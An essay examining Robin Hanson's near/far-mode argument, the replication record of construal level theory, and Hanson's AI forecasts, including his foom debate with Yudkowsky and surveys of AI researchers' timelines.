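# Robin Hanson's near and far modes and reasoning about AI futures

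## Near mode, far mode and Hanson's argument about the future

Near mode and far mode are two styles of thinking. A person in near mode thinks concretely, attends to context and notices practical obstacles. The same person in far mode relies on broad categories, ideals and simple theories. The economist Robin Hanson, who writes about the two modes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, took the idea from construal level theory, a psychological account of how people think about things that feel distant. He argued that far mode distorts our pictures of the future, including the future of artificial intelligence. His argument implies that people should think about AI outcomes in near mode. Whether this is good advice depends on whether the psychology is right and whether concrete thinking gives better forecasts.

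Robin D. Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He has degrees in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He was a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024.

### Construal level theory

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory to explain why people judge the same event differently depending on how far off it is. To construe something is to form a mental picture of it, which can be more or less abstract. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Lure of Tomorrow* gives the example of locking a door. At home, people think about how they do it, by turning a key. When the door is 3,000 miles away, they think about why they do it, for security and personal safety.

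In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman call the key-turning kind of picture a low-level construal and the security kind a high-level construal. By their test, changing a high-level feature greatly changes the meaning of the thing, while changing a low-level feature hardly affects it. For a computer, processing power is a high-level feature and the colour of the frame is a low-level one.

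Distance here means psychological distance, or how far something feels from oneself, here and now. In their 2008 *Science* review, *The psychology of transcending the here and now*, Liberman and Trope name four kinds: distance in time, distance in space, social distance (a stranger feels further away than a friend) and hypotheticality (an imagined or unlikely event feels further away than a real one).

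The central claim is that distance makes thinking more abstract, even when a person knows as much about the distant event as about the near one. The effect also works in reverse. In four studies, Liberman, Trope and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity*, found that people who thought about why one does an activity, rather than how, judged a more distant time appropriate for it. One kind of distance also brings the others to mind. Bownds (2008), a blogger on the mind sciences, quotes an example from the *Science* review in which people completing the sentence "A long time ago, in a ____ place" tend to write "far away" rather than "nearby". According to *The Common Currency of Psychological Distance*, people infer that whatever is far in one way is far in every other way.

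Distance in time affects what people want and what they expect. When a guest lecture is a long way off, its appeal depends more on how interesting it will be and less on whether the timing is convenient. Incidental details usually make forecasters less confident, and a high-level construal leaves those details out. So people may predict the distant future as confidently as the near future, or more so, even though they know less about it. In *Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (2006), participants were more confident in theory-based predictions about psychology experiments when the experiments were further in the future.

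Trope and Liberman think the habit of beginning with generalities starts out sensible, because details about a future event usually arrive only as it approaches, and people can often put off deciding until then. It becomes a problem when it carries over to cases where people already have the details. Experiments can check whether this happens, and Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) ran four such tests across many laboratories in *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*.

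### "Abstract/Distant Future Bias"

Hanson read the *Science* review within days of its publication. On 26 November 2008 he posted "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the anthology *Our Thinking*. The post's argument has four steps.

1. The near list. Some ideas bring each other to mind: here, now, me and us; likely, real, local events that depart from the trend; concrete, unstructured details that depend on context and have no bearing on one's goal; safe and feasible acts; minor local concerns; people close to us, whose traits seem changeable.
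2. The far list. Other ideas also bring each other to mind: there, then and them; unlikely, hypothetical, worldwide events that follow the trend; abstract features tied to a goal; desirable but risky acts; grand symbolic concerns; confident predictions and polarised judgements; strangers, whose traits seem fixed.
3. The premise. In reality the items on each list mostly do not go together.
4. The conclusion. We know one far thing about the distant future, which is that it is distant, and our minds supply the rest of the far list. So we misjudge it. (We misjudge the present too, for the matching reason, but Hanson's main interest is the future.)

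In the post, Hanson gives no argument for the premise, but it is plausible. The psychologists share it, noting in a passage that Hanson quotes in a later post, *Near-Far Summary*, that an event of long ago may have happened nearby and to a friend. But the premise holds better for some items than for others. We do know less about the distant future, so our picture of it should be sketchy and hypothetical. The mistake is to treat that sketchiness as a feature of the future itself, and to expect a world with few kinds of people, few kinds of house and one big conflict. The people who live in that future will find it as varied and detailed as we find the present.

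### The errors he predicts

Hanson's 2008 post lists the errors briefly. *The Future Seems Shiny*, posted on 19 October 2010, gives examples, many from science fiction.

Hanson expects people to be overconfident about the future and, above all, to trust simple theories too much. They treat their theories as laws with rare exceptions, when the theories describe weak tendencies at best. He observes that natural resource prices rarely rise, yet people readily believe the theory that resources will soon run out and prices will soar. People also reason about the future by loose analogy, using broad words like "progress", "exploitation" and "intelligence", and seldom build mathematical models of it.

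He also expects people to neglect feasibility. In far mode, we give more weight to ideals and less to practical constraints, so we imagine that future groups will have little trouble coordinating on common ends. We also imagine that money will stop mattering, as in *Star Trek*, and that great inventions will come from flashes of genius, though they tend to need many people working through tedious detail for decades.

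In far mode, we also sort things into a few types with little variation within each. Film-makers dress everybody in the future in similar clothes, and storytellers divide its inhabitants into Eloi and Morlocks, Romulans and Klingons, or humans and robots. If such groups also have strong ideals and coordinate easily, uncompromising war between them becomes very easy to imagine. In 2008 Hanson had written more bluntly that we seem primed to see history as an inevitable march towards a global conflict with a united and alien "them", and to make reckless plans for fighting it.

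The title of the 2010 post comes from a milder effect. Distant things look bluer and show little texture, and blue looks cold, so people picture a smooth, cool, shiny future. Feelings also fade with distance, and Hanson thinks that in far mode even human extinction may not seem to matter much. Far mode would make a war with machines easier to believe in, but also easier to be calm about.

### How far the argument reaches

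Hanson grants in both posts that a biased expectation may still be true. In 2010 he revisits his list and allows that the future may really be blue, cold and full of uniform groups in conflict. He asks only that readers consider whether they expect such things because of evidence or because their minds work that way.

How much does that leave? Suppose someone vividly expects a war between humans and machines. The standard rule for updating on evidence is

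odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of having this expectation if the war is coming ÷ chance of having it if no war is coming).

If Hanson is right, far mode produces the expectation whether or not the war is coming. The expectation is then about equally likely in both cases, so its vividness is no evidence for the war. But it doesn't lower the odds of war either, or weaken an independent argument for the war based on how the machines work.

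The argument cannot support the rival picture that Hanson sets beside the war, for the same reason. He describes trillions of quirky future creatures, not fundamentally different from us, busy with everyday pleasures and mostly at peace in varied local cultures. He presents this as a prospect that people neglect, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. Still, the picture could easily be biased too. Hanson writes in 2010 that far things tend to seem happy, and this is a happy picture of something very far away. The quirkiness and variety do come from the near list, but "us" is also on that list. Someone who imagines the distant future full of creatures much like ourselves may just be applying near associations where they don't belong. Hanson's own premise implies that the near items go together in reality no better than the far ones do.

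Hanson did apply some of this suspicion to himself. In "Doubting My Far Mind" (2010), he concludes that he can't trust his far mind to tell him much about what he really wants, though this is a doubt about his goals, not his forecasts. "We Add Near, Average Far" (2012) comes closer to a remedy. He writes there that the futurists who attract attention harp on one plausible idea, while the accurate ones probably use hundreds of clues, many of them weak. He bases this guess on Philip Tetlock's research on foreign policy experts, in which experts who drew on many considerations were more accurate than those who relied on one.

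### Can anyone refute it?

Readers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, raised a more basic doubt. They were responding to a post by botogol (2010), *Far & Near / Runaway Trolleys / The Proximity Of (Fat) Strangers*, about whether you should push a fat man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Botogol had heard a talk on this trolley problem while sitting next to the man cast as the victim, and felt that his presence brought the question nearer. A commenter called Psychohistorian objected that botogol had decided what counted as near only after noticing a change of judgement. One can label any two conflicting intuitions near and far in this way. A proper test would state in advance what the near view and the far view each suggest, then check what people think. Psychohistorian had seen few such tests.

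Hanson asked in reply whether Psychohistorian would really call a concept from "dozens of academic papers" meaningless because it was hard to apply to one case. Psychohistorian answered that having a major limitation is different from being meaningless, and that Freud and phrenology had plenty of papers too. Another commenter, SilasBarta, had looked up the near and far lists on LessWrong's wiki and found two collections of vaguely related terms.

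I think Hanson's reply works for laboratory research but not for his own use of the theory.

Experimenters tell people that an event is near or far in the future, then measure how abstractly they think about it. Nobody has set the distance in advance for a belief like "robots will war with humans", and in such cases the scheme is loose enough to fit opposite results. Events that follow the trend are on the far list, yet Hanson also counts it as far thinking when people expect resource prices to break their trend. Far things tend to seem happy, yet imagined far futures are full of war. In 2009 Hanson wrote that the theory explains most of the biases he knows and cares about, and anyone using it should be a little worried that it covers so much.

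He has, however, revised how he applies the distinction to disagreement. In January 2009 he argued that people disagree because they explain their own views by detailed reasons and other people's by fixed traits. In July 2010 he wrote that new data suggested a different account, citing four studies in which people who thought concretely took more notice of a stranger's opinion than people who thought abstractly.

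### Is near mode a good standard?

About four years after the first post, Hanson argued in *Beware Far Values* that far mode gives values too much weight. In near choices, such as what to eat for lunch or whether to hit the snooze button, he thinks people balance basic values against practical constraints about right. In far choices they give values much more weight, and he sees no good reason why values should matter more there. One of his examples is futurists who agree that democracy is good and so become too confident that nice futures will be democratic and undemocratic ones hellish.

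Commenters on Hanson's post disputed the claim about near choices. People repeatedly hit the snooze button, eat badly, drive home drunk and take bribes. From a distance, the same people sign up for automatic savings and gym memberships to guard against such lapses. Those defending the post replied that these lapses may come from choosing some basic values over others, not from too much attention to practical constraints. That defence is partly right, since driving drunk is not practical. But if near mode lets people put a passing pleasure ahead of a lasting value, it has its own bias and is a poor standard for judging far mode. Hanson concedes part of this in *Near-Far Summary*, where he credits far thinking with the perspective and self-control that civilisation needs, while also calling far minds "more deluded and hypocritical".

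Another commenter offered the innocent explanation that people naturally rely on values when thinking far ahead because practical constraints are hard to foresee at a distance, whereas they know their values equally well at any range. Hanson's follow-up post, *You Don't Rule The World*, partly answers this. He notes that people also ignore political constraints, which they usually say they understand well. They talk about what they would do if they ruled the world, and rarely about which compromises might be possible. He infers that they are declaring their values to show loyalty to their own side. But this answer introduces a second cause. If loyalty explains the talk of values, distance may explain rather little of it, and asking people to think concretely would not remove their wish to look loyal.

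### The inside view and the outside view

Hanson also distinguishes between inside and outside views, which are easy to confuse with near and far, and there his advice seems to point the other way. He posted *Beware the Inside View* in July 2007, more than a year before he wrote about construal level theory. In it he describes working on a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he was sure that he had ruled out every place where a piece could go, and he was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing. He rejected that conclusion, despite his careful search, because so many missing pieces would be very unusual, and in the end one piece was missing.

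The terms come from psychology, and Hanson quotes a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo for the definitions. An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles, scenarios of how things will go, and current trends. An outside view ignores those details and is based on the record of similar cases. In an example from LessWrong's *Inside Outside View*, someone who can do a fifth of a project each day expects to finish in five days, which is the inside view. The same person has finished every earlier project just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, so the outside view is that this one will take 30 days. Kahneman and Lovallo thought that when both views are applied with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to be realistic, although it will miss extreme and exceptional events.

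Near and far differ in how abstract the thinking is. Inside and outside differ in where the evidence comes from. The two distinctions cross, as they would for someone forecasting when a new railway will open:

| | Inside view | Outside view |
|---|---|---|
| Near mode | Work through the permits, land purchases and tunnels for this line | Look up the delays on twenty particular earlier lines |
| Far mode | Reason that a determined country builds quickly | Recall that big projects always run late |

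Kahneman and Lovallo's definition of the inside view includes extrapolating current trends, but Hanson lists following the trend under far mode, so the inside view can overlap with far mode.

A detailed story about the future therefore meets the demand for near-mode thinking, but it is still an inside view, subject to all the problems Hanson warned about in 2007. Kahneman and Lovallo call it a serious error to assume that the outcomes of the most likely scenarios are also the most likely outcomes. A forecaster can respect both warnings by looking for concrete detail in the record of past cases. This is easy enough with jigsaws and deadlines, but much harder with something that has no close precedent, because people must first agree on which cases are similar. Hanson had no rule for such situations. In "Are Meta Views Outside Views?" (2008), he doubted that anyone knows much about which topics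 favour which view, and suspected that any useful rule for choosing would itself have to come from comparing earlier choices of the same kind.

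## Experiments on whether distance makes thinking abstract

Hanson's argument depends on the claim that people think more abstractly about things that feel distant. Liberman and Trope published the first test of this claim in 1998, in *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future decisions*. They gave 32 people a list of 19 everyday activities and asked some to imagine doing them "tomorrow" and the others "next year". For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one, such as "applying brush strokes" and "making the room look fresh" for painting a room. A participant's score was the number of abstract descriptions they chose.

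People who imagined next year scored higher. The effect size, d, was 0.92, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations. To get a feel for this, pick one person at random from each group and ask how often the "next year" person has the more abstract score. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width,

chance = Φ(d ÷ √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no effect the chance is 50%. At d = 0.92 it is about 74%.

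In *Spatial distance and mental construal of social events* (2006), Fujita and colleagues got a similar result for physical distance. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving into a new apartment just under 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away, near Los Angeles. Students who imagined the distant apartment chose more abstract descriptions of what they would do there (d = 0.55).

*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) pooled 267 experiments from 106 papers. It found a reliable, medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction, and on the judgements and behaviour that abstraction is supposed to change. The effects held up across different researchers and settings, and the theory looked secure at the time.

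### Why the early results may be too large

Most of these experiments were small. The median sample was 70 people, and Calderon and colleagues calculate that a typical experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was 0.68 or more. If the true effect is much smaller, a small experiment will usually miss it, and will detect it only when chance exaggerates the difference between the groups. If journals publish mainly the successes, the average published effect will be too high, and pooling the published results won't correct it.

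Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the Soderberg data with a method meant to correct for such bias. Their estimate of the direct effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. They also found far more positive results than experiments of this size should produce.

The correction may be too strong. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, argues that the method shrinks real effects towards zero, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that there is no effect. The blog is nonetheless critical of the theory. An earlier post, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), predicted that a large replication would find an effect below d = 0.2.

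Alison Ledgerwood, a co-author of the 2015 meta-analysis, also came to think that it had probably overestimated the effect. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021), Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood reported a larger test of distance in time, with a preregistered analysis plan. They asked students to spend a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year ahead, then gave them the full 25-item version of the questionnaire. Among the 485 students kept in the analysis, those imagining next year chose 13.88 abstract descriptions on average, and those imagining tomorrow chose 12.60. The difference is a d of 0.28, which means that a randomly chosen student from the "next year" group would have a more abstract score than one from the "tomorrow" group about 58% of the time.

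Sánchez and colleagues also list earlier experiments that used the same questionnaire. The four largest effects came from studies with between 26 and 68 participants. The largest study on the list, an unpublished 2009 experiment by Bar-Anan with 897 participants, found a small effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

### The replication in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues ran a much bigger test, published in final form in April 2026. Laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable answers from 11,775 people, most of them students. A computer randomly assigned each person to one of four experiments and to either its near or its far version. All four used the 1998 questionnaire or a selection of its items.

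The experiment on time repeated Liberman and Trope's, and the one on space repeated Fujita's with local place names. In Gothenburg, for example, the near apartment was under 5 km away and the far one was over 1,200 km away, outside Kiruna. The team found no suitable original study for the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same designs. For social distance, participants imagined somebody else doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or about Paul, who is 44 and doesn't. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, and the chance of that was either 95% or 5%.

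| Distance | Near and far versions | Average abstract choices, near and far | d in the replication (95% confidence interval) | d in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 9.09; 9.41 (of 19) | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.92 |
| Space | Near home; a distant city | 8.31; 8.41 (of 13) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.55 |
| Social | Similar person; dissimilar person | 10.60; 9.28 (of 25) | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | No original |
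| Likelihood | 95% chance; 5% chance | 4.53; 4.62 (of 9) | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | No original |

Only time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. Moving the activities from tomorrow to next year raised the number of abstract answers by an average of about a third of one answer out of 19. At d = 0.08, a random person asked about next year would answer more abstractly than a random person asked about tomorrow about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if time had no effect. The 1998 study had 32 participants, but an experimenter would need nearly 5,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

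The time effect was also uneven, appearing in five of the 19 activities and reversing in another five. A general shift towards abstract thinking should push most of the answers the same way.

The social result clearly contradicts the theory, because people described a dissimilar person's actions more concretely than a similar person's. The cause seems to be a flaw in the questionnaire, whose abstract descriptions tend to be more flattering. For example, participants had to describe resisting temptation as either "saying 'no'" or "showing moral courage". A reviewer had spotted this before the experiments began, and people in a pretest did rate the abstract descriptions as more positive (d = 0.75). The team checked the data from an older study and concluded that the flaw was probably harmless. But participants chose the more flattering descriptions, which were the abstract ones, for people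 like themselves. Once the team adjusted for this, the social effect vanished (d = 0.006).

The same adjustment raised the estimate in the experiment on time to d = 0.12, slightly more in line with the theory. The estimates for space and likelihood hardly changed.

### Objections to the replication

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, defends the theory and attributes the failure to how the team ran the tests. The problems it lists are inattentive participants, participants answering in a non-native language, poor translations, and confusing or weak ways of suggesting distance.

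The team could check some of these objections against its data. About 17% of participants couldn't correctly recall the distance they had read about, but excluding them left the estimate for time at 0.08, though the confidence interval then just included zero. If bad translations were hiding a large effect, the results should have varied between countries or languages, but they didn't vary noticeably.

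The complaint about weak manipulations is harder to dismiss. The team did ask participants how distant the situations felt, and they rated next year as much further away than tomorrow, but each person rated a situation from an experiment they had not taken part in. A participant could agree that next year is further off than tomorrow without picturing next year while clicking through a list of chores. Sánchez and colleagues made their students spend a minute picturing it, and found a larger effect. Liberman and Trope's participants first described seven activities in their own words, a task that the replication left out, partly on its reviewers' advice. The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the team's data and a new replication, and both show an effect of time.

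Distance in time probably does make people think slightly more abstractly, at least when they make an effort to imagine it. The best-conducted studies put the effect between d = 0.1 and d = 0.3. This is a much weaker claim than the one Hanson read in 2008, and there is less support for an effect from other kinds of distance.

Another project suggests the problem goes beyond one questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, describes replications of 20 randomly chosen studies of the theory, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Nineteen of the studies failed to replicate. Even the larger samples may be too small to detect a weak effect, so the audit is better evidence that the original results were exaggerated than that the effects are zero.

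The questionnaire has limits, and a second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about measurement. The team tested five measures of abstraction and chose this one because only it worked as intended when they told people directly to think abstractly or concretely. The effect was large (d = 1.42), so the questionnaire can detect a change in abstraction. But it only measures whether people think about why they do something or how they do it. According to the theory, abstract thinking also means using broad categories in place of particular examples, which the questionnaire doesn't measure. That kind of abstraction matters most for Hanson's claim that people fill the future with a few uniform groups.

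### Abstract language online

Evidence from ordinary writing is more favorable to the theory. In *Concreteness and Psychological Distance in Natural Language Use*, Snefjella and Kuperman (2015) started with a list of 40,000 English words that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). "Essentialness" scored 1.04 and "pitbull" scored 5. They collected tweets that named one of 30 large American cities, calculated how far each writer was from the city, and averaged the ratings of the words in each tweet.

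In almost 480,000 tweets, the language became more abstract with distance. The average concreteness rating fell by about half a point, or 12.5% of the scale, from the nearest writers to the furthest. This drop is substantial, at slightly more than one standard deviation of the ratings of individual tweets. Snefjella and Kuperman also examined some 266,000 passages containing the phrase "years ago" from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The language became more abstract as writers looked further back, but the rating fell by only about a tenth of a point between one year and 999 years.

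The tweets and the experiments probably differ because people in different places write about different things. Somebody in Chicago may complain about a particular bus, while somebody in Seattle is more likely to mention Chicago's politics or its baseball. People in the two cities also know different amounts about Chicago. The experimenters gave everyone the same activities and changed only the distance, so their results, unlike the tweets, isolate the effect of distance.

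The pattern in the tweets fits this explanation. Language became more abstract with distance most quickly within about 30 km of the city centre, roughly the edge of a typical city in the sample, and hardly changed beyond 100 km. Snefjella and Kuperman suggest that writers lose their immediate experience of the city as they leave it. If distance alone were responsible, the replication should have found a clear effect from moving an imaginary apartment from 5 km to 1,200 km away, since most of the drop in the tweets' concreteness falls within that range.

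The tweets support a modest version of Hanson's view, in which people talk about remote things in general terms. But people may do this because they know less about remote things. According to the theory, distance makes people think more abstractly even when they know as much about the remote thing as the near one.

### What is left of Hanson's argument

The claim that distance makes thinking abstract has lost most of its experimental support. If imagining next year barely changes people's answers, distance alone does little to put them in far mode.

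The effect might be larger for events 50 years away. Soderberg and colleagues found that the size of the time gap mattered, but the studies they placed on a timeline covered gaps of only a day to a year, and the replication's gap was also a year. The questions were also about a person's own chores, while Hanson is interested in whole societies of strangers. Extending the theory from house-cleaning next year to wars next century was always speculative, and it is harder to justify now that the effect is so small over shorter gaps.

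The replication doesn't affect other parts of Hanson's argument. It didn't test whether one kind of distance brings the others to mind. That could be true even if distance doesn't make people think abstractly, and it could still lead them to expect a future full of strangers and unlikely events. Hanson's premise that the items on each list mostly don't go together in reality is a claim about the world, so experiments on how people think can't refute it. His observations about science fiction are still accurate, but they may have other explanations. Film-makers do dress everyone in the future alike, but they might do it to save money on costumes, or because audiences need to tell the two sides apart.

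The replication also did not test the errors that Hanson predicts, such as overconfidence and too much weight on ideals. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge both good and bad acts more strongly when the acts are distant, which would fit Hanson's view that far mode magnifies values. But four larger studies in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* found no systematic effect of distance in time, although social distance did have an effect.

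Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on abstraction could produce the large effects on judgement that earlier researchers reported. Perhaps small samples and selective publication inflated those effects as well. Or the effects may be real but have another cause. For example, people might be bolder about the distant future because nobody will check their predictions soon. Hanson would then be right that people are overconfident but wrong about why, and learning to think concretely about the future might not make them any less overconfident.

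## Hanson's AI forecasts and the surveys of researchers

Hanson's first post about near and far thinking was part of an argument about AI. In late 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who worries about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a series of blog posts debating foom, the scenario in which one AI improves itself so fast that it soon overpowers everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected foom because an AI that understood AI research could use each improvement in its own intelligence to find the next one. Hanson thought foom was possible but unlikely.

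Hanson wanted to judge foom by cases that people already understood. He imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world, and asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but a few years later it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, so a small team with a few big insights doesn't get far ahead of everyone else.

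### "Test Near, Apply Far"

On 3 December 2008, a week after his first near-far post, Hanson stated the rule behind this approach, which is that people should reason about distant things using abstractions that have already worked nearby. He argued that abstractions are very easy to invent, so people need to check which ones are useful, and they can do this best on familiar cases. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. For example, an astronomer who invents a new kind of matter to fill the voids in the distant universe should first try to find or make some close to home.

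The rule lets people think abstractly about the future, as long as they use abstractions that have worked well elsewhere. Hanson doesn't mention AI in the post, but in a later one, *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they use untested abstractions.

The abstraction Hanson most distrusts is "intelligence", treated as a single quantity that a machine can increase. In "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), which Panickssery reprints in *Our Future*, he imagines that somebody discovers the beginnings of a general theory of betterness. They use it to improve themselves, which helps them improve the theory, and after a few rounds they are so good at investing, campaigning or fighting that they rule the world. This sounds silly because "betterness" is mostly a word for what we want, and we have no reason to expect a powerful theory of it. Hanson thinks "intelligence"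 is similar, because people who call a person or a firm intelligent mean that it has many useful mental abilities, and there is generally no quick way to improve them all. He allows an exception for removing a handicap, as when a drug wears off and someone can think clearly again.

Hanson's comparison of intelligence to "betterness" is unfair in one respect, because a single learning process might underlie many mental abilities, while little connects better jokes to better armies. Evidence for such a process has grown since 2011. In "Foom Update" (2022), Hanson noted that recent AI systems with fairly simple designs and very large datasets did well on an "impressively wide range of tasks". If one method improves so many abilities together, intelligence is less like betterness than he supposed. This doesn't establish foom, however. Hanson also pointed out that the best systems were not far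 ahead of their rivals and had done almost nothing to improve themselves.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered "Test Near, Apply Far" the next day, in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He agreed that people should, where possible, use concepts they can check against history, but objected that several concepts usually fit history equally well and may lead to different predictions about the future.

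One of his examples was Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every 18 months. Perhaps it doubles with every 18 months on the calendar. Or perhaps it doubles with every 18 months of thinking by researchers. The record can't tell these apart, because the researchers have always been human and have always thought at human speed. Now suppose that the researchers are programs running on the latest chips, so that they think twice as fast after each doubling. If the calendar is what matters, each doubling still takes 18 months. If thinking is what matters, the doublings take

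18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months in total,

and computing power shoots up within three years until something else runs short.

Hanson replied that he relied where possible on fields such as growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing their ideas against data. He offered his own model of an economy with machine workers as an early, crude attempt to do this. Yudkowsky objected that the model left out machines that think faster than people, and asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson defended his model as a simple version of a standard one, but he didn't give a general rule for how many new assumptions are too many.

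Yudkowsky also asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, would have helped anyone foresee the effects of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. I think this is the rule's weak point. It protects people from newly invented theories, but when something really new is coming, it may leave them with no theory that fits.

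### The 2012 progress estimates

To forecast when AI would arrive, Hanson looked for evidence in the experience of people who had worked on it for decades. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In August 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI, where a demonstration of a program that described short videos impressed him most. Human judges rated 26.7% of the program's sentences true.

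As Hanson reports in *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his area had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate, then

years left = 20 ÷ f − 20.

This gives 180 years at 10% and 380 years at 5%. Hanson concluded more loosely that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

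Over the next five years he put the question to other experts and added their answers to the post. He asked them to judge each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever happened to succeed. These are most of the answers:

| Year | Expert and field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
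| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early vision | 5% | Slower |
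| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley, big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

The forecast is very sensitive to the acceleration reported in the last column. None of the experts Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed any, but all three he asked between July 2015 and July 2016 said that progress had recently sped up. If a field has covered 5% of the distance in the past 20 years and its pace doubles every 20 years, it has about 68 years left, rather than the 380 it would have at a constant pace.

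### Why Hanson trusted these answers

In September 2019 two interviewers from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, suggested to Hanson that his estimate was longer than many researchers'. He gave his reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

Hanson accepted that researchers tend to say 40 or 50 years when asked how long AI will take. But he doubted this estimate, because researchers give much later dates when asked how long it will be before most people lose their jobs. He argued that if computers can do everything more cheaply, they will take the jobs, so the two answers should be close.

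Hanson explained the mismatch with construal level theory. People say "sure" when asked whether they will have a happy marriage, but when asked whether their present relationship will go well next week, they think of everything that could go wrong, even though a happy marriage is made up of such weeks. A question about AI in general, like the one about marriage, leads people to apply a simple theory confidently and overlook the messy details. But someone who has struggled with one set of problems for 20 years will remember the obstacles nobody has overcome when asked how far that area has come. Hanson thought such recollections were a more reliable basis for projection, provided that the field's problems, tools, people and incentives stayed similar.

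AI could arrive soon even if the average wait is long. If the average wait were 200 years and AI were equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance would be 0.5% each year. Hanson thought this was too high for the near future, because innovation mostly comes in many small steps and experienced researchers could tell that they were not close.

The weak results on distance barely undermine this argument, because both of Hanson's questions are about the same distant event and differ in what they bring to mind. Calderon and colleagues found a large effect when they told people directly how to think, and a question about someone's own field could plausibly work the same way. It is less clear that concrete thinking makes the forecast more accurate.

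### The surveys by Grace and colleagues

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the first survey, in 2016, 352 researchers responded, 21% of those contacted, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the next two surveys, from 2022 and 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025). In July 2025, Grace wrote in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon.

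The surveys include two questions about human-level AI. One asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both tell respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore how quickly employers would adopt it. The team turned each person's answers into a probability curve and averaged the curves. These are the years in which the average reaches 50%:

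| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the forecast was 24 years for tasks, based on 1,714 people's answers, and 93 years for occupations, based on 774. A gap of almost 70 years is very odd, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The difference is also larger than the factor of about two that Hanson remembered in 2019.

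His explanation fits one detail of the survey. Before answering about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Somebody who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find full automation harder to believe in. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, list this among the possible causes, but they also list several that have nothing to do with near and far mode:

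- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace people.

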